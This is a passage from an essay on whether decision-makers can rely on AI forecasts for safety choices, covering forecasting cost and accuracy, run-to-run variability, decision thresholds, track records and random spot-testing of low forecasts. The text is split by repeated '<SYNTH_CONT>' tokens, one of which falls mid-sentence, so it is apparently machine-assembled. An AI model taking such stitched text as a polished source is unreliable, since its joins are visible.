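People who used the model to confirm their own guess did worse than someone who always answers 0.5. Officials who decide on a release and then ask an AI whether it is safe would be doing much the same thing. But Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, two groups had only nine members, and the people who reasoned well with the model also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. Ming also excluded someone with a negative Brier score, which is impossible, so the data may contain other mistakes.

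### Why use them at all

Human forecasts are often slow, expensive or unavailable. When Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, it gave a 7% chance, in five minutes and for $8. Preseen gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5–10%. A team of superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks, so few organisations would ask them about a minor safeguard. There is also evidence that AI forecasts are good on questions with a track record. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported the first win by an AI in the seasonal Metaculus Cup.

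People also make large errors about AI itself. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters expected the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They underestimated the best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by a wider margin, and underestimates are more dangerous for someone planning safeguards. Vivalt (2026) argues in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* that when a policy hasn't been tested in a randomised trial, an AI forecast is useful if it improves on the human forecast officials would otherwise use, even if it isn't as good as a trial.

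De Neufville argues that a single probability has never been much use to decision-makers, who also need to know why an event is likely and what would change its probability. An AI forecaster is fast enough to answer dozens of such follow-up questions at little cost.

A model's answers to the same question can vary substantially from run to run. In Kauk's study, the reliability of a single run was 0.54, on a scale where 1 means repeated runs agree perfectly. Averaging five runs, which still takes little compute, raised it to 0.85.

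The case for consulting AI forecasts is strong, but the case for dropping a precaution because a forecast puts the risk low is much weaker. The best evidence of forecasting skill comes from frequent events with quick outcomes, while the most serious safety errors involve rare events, which provide few or no outcomes to check forecasts against.

### What to ask for before relying on a forecast

A decision-maker should write down the cost, the loss and the resulting threshold before seeing any forecast, to guard against accepting only welcome forecasts. Alexander's movement had put its money and energy into the AI treaty, and when the forecasts were low, he decided that the question was outside what AI forecasters are good at. He may be right, and he notes that AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting AI progress. But he also says that it looks bad to reject the forecasters the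 first time they seriously challenge his views.

The threshold also determines how wrong a forecast can be without changing the decision. If the threshold is 5%, a forecast of 40% supports taking the precaution even if the forecast is several times too high, but a forecast of 2% supports skipping the precaution only if the true chance is less than two and a half times the forecast. Few models have a good enough record on safety questions to justify relying on that degree of accuracy.

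People making safety decisions should also ask for the model's track record on questions with a similar subject, horizon and range of probabilities. A rank on a general benchmark is a poor substitute. The record should use forecasts made before the outcomes occurred. It should show how many forecasts were near the decision threshold, how many of those events happened, and how the cost of following the forecasts compares with the cost of always taking the precaution. If the developer has applied a recalibration rule, the record should show results on later questions than those used to fit it, because such rules can stop working when the model changes.

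A decision-maker also needs to see the comparison events behind the base rate and the original source of each important fact, since several articles may repeat one rumour. The model should forecast before anyone shows it a market price or tells it what the developer prefers. It helps to have a person make a separate forecast before reading the model's answer. It also helps to give agreement among several models much less weight than agreement among several independent opinions. For any quantity that grows over time, the decision-maker should ask for a range.

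Where a direct test is possible, developers should use the forecast only to choose which tests to run first. They should also test some randomly chosen cases with low forecasts, because otherwise nobody will find out if those forecasts are wrong. This takes time, because a developer who tests one in ten of the cases that a model forecasts at 2% will need 850 such cases to get the 85 results that would probably reveal a true rate of 8%.

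Some questions will never have a usable track record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to use forecasts of very capable AI to structure scenarios, and to ask how the forecasts change under different policies. For a government planning for dangerous capabilities, the useful result may then be a list of early warning signs and the precautions it would take if they appeared. The probability would be only a rough guide to which scenario to prepare for first.
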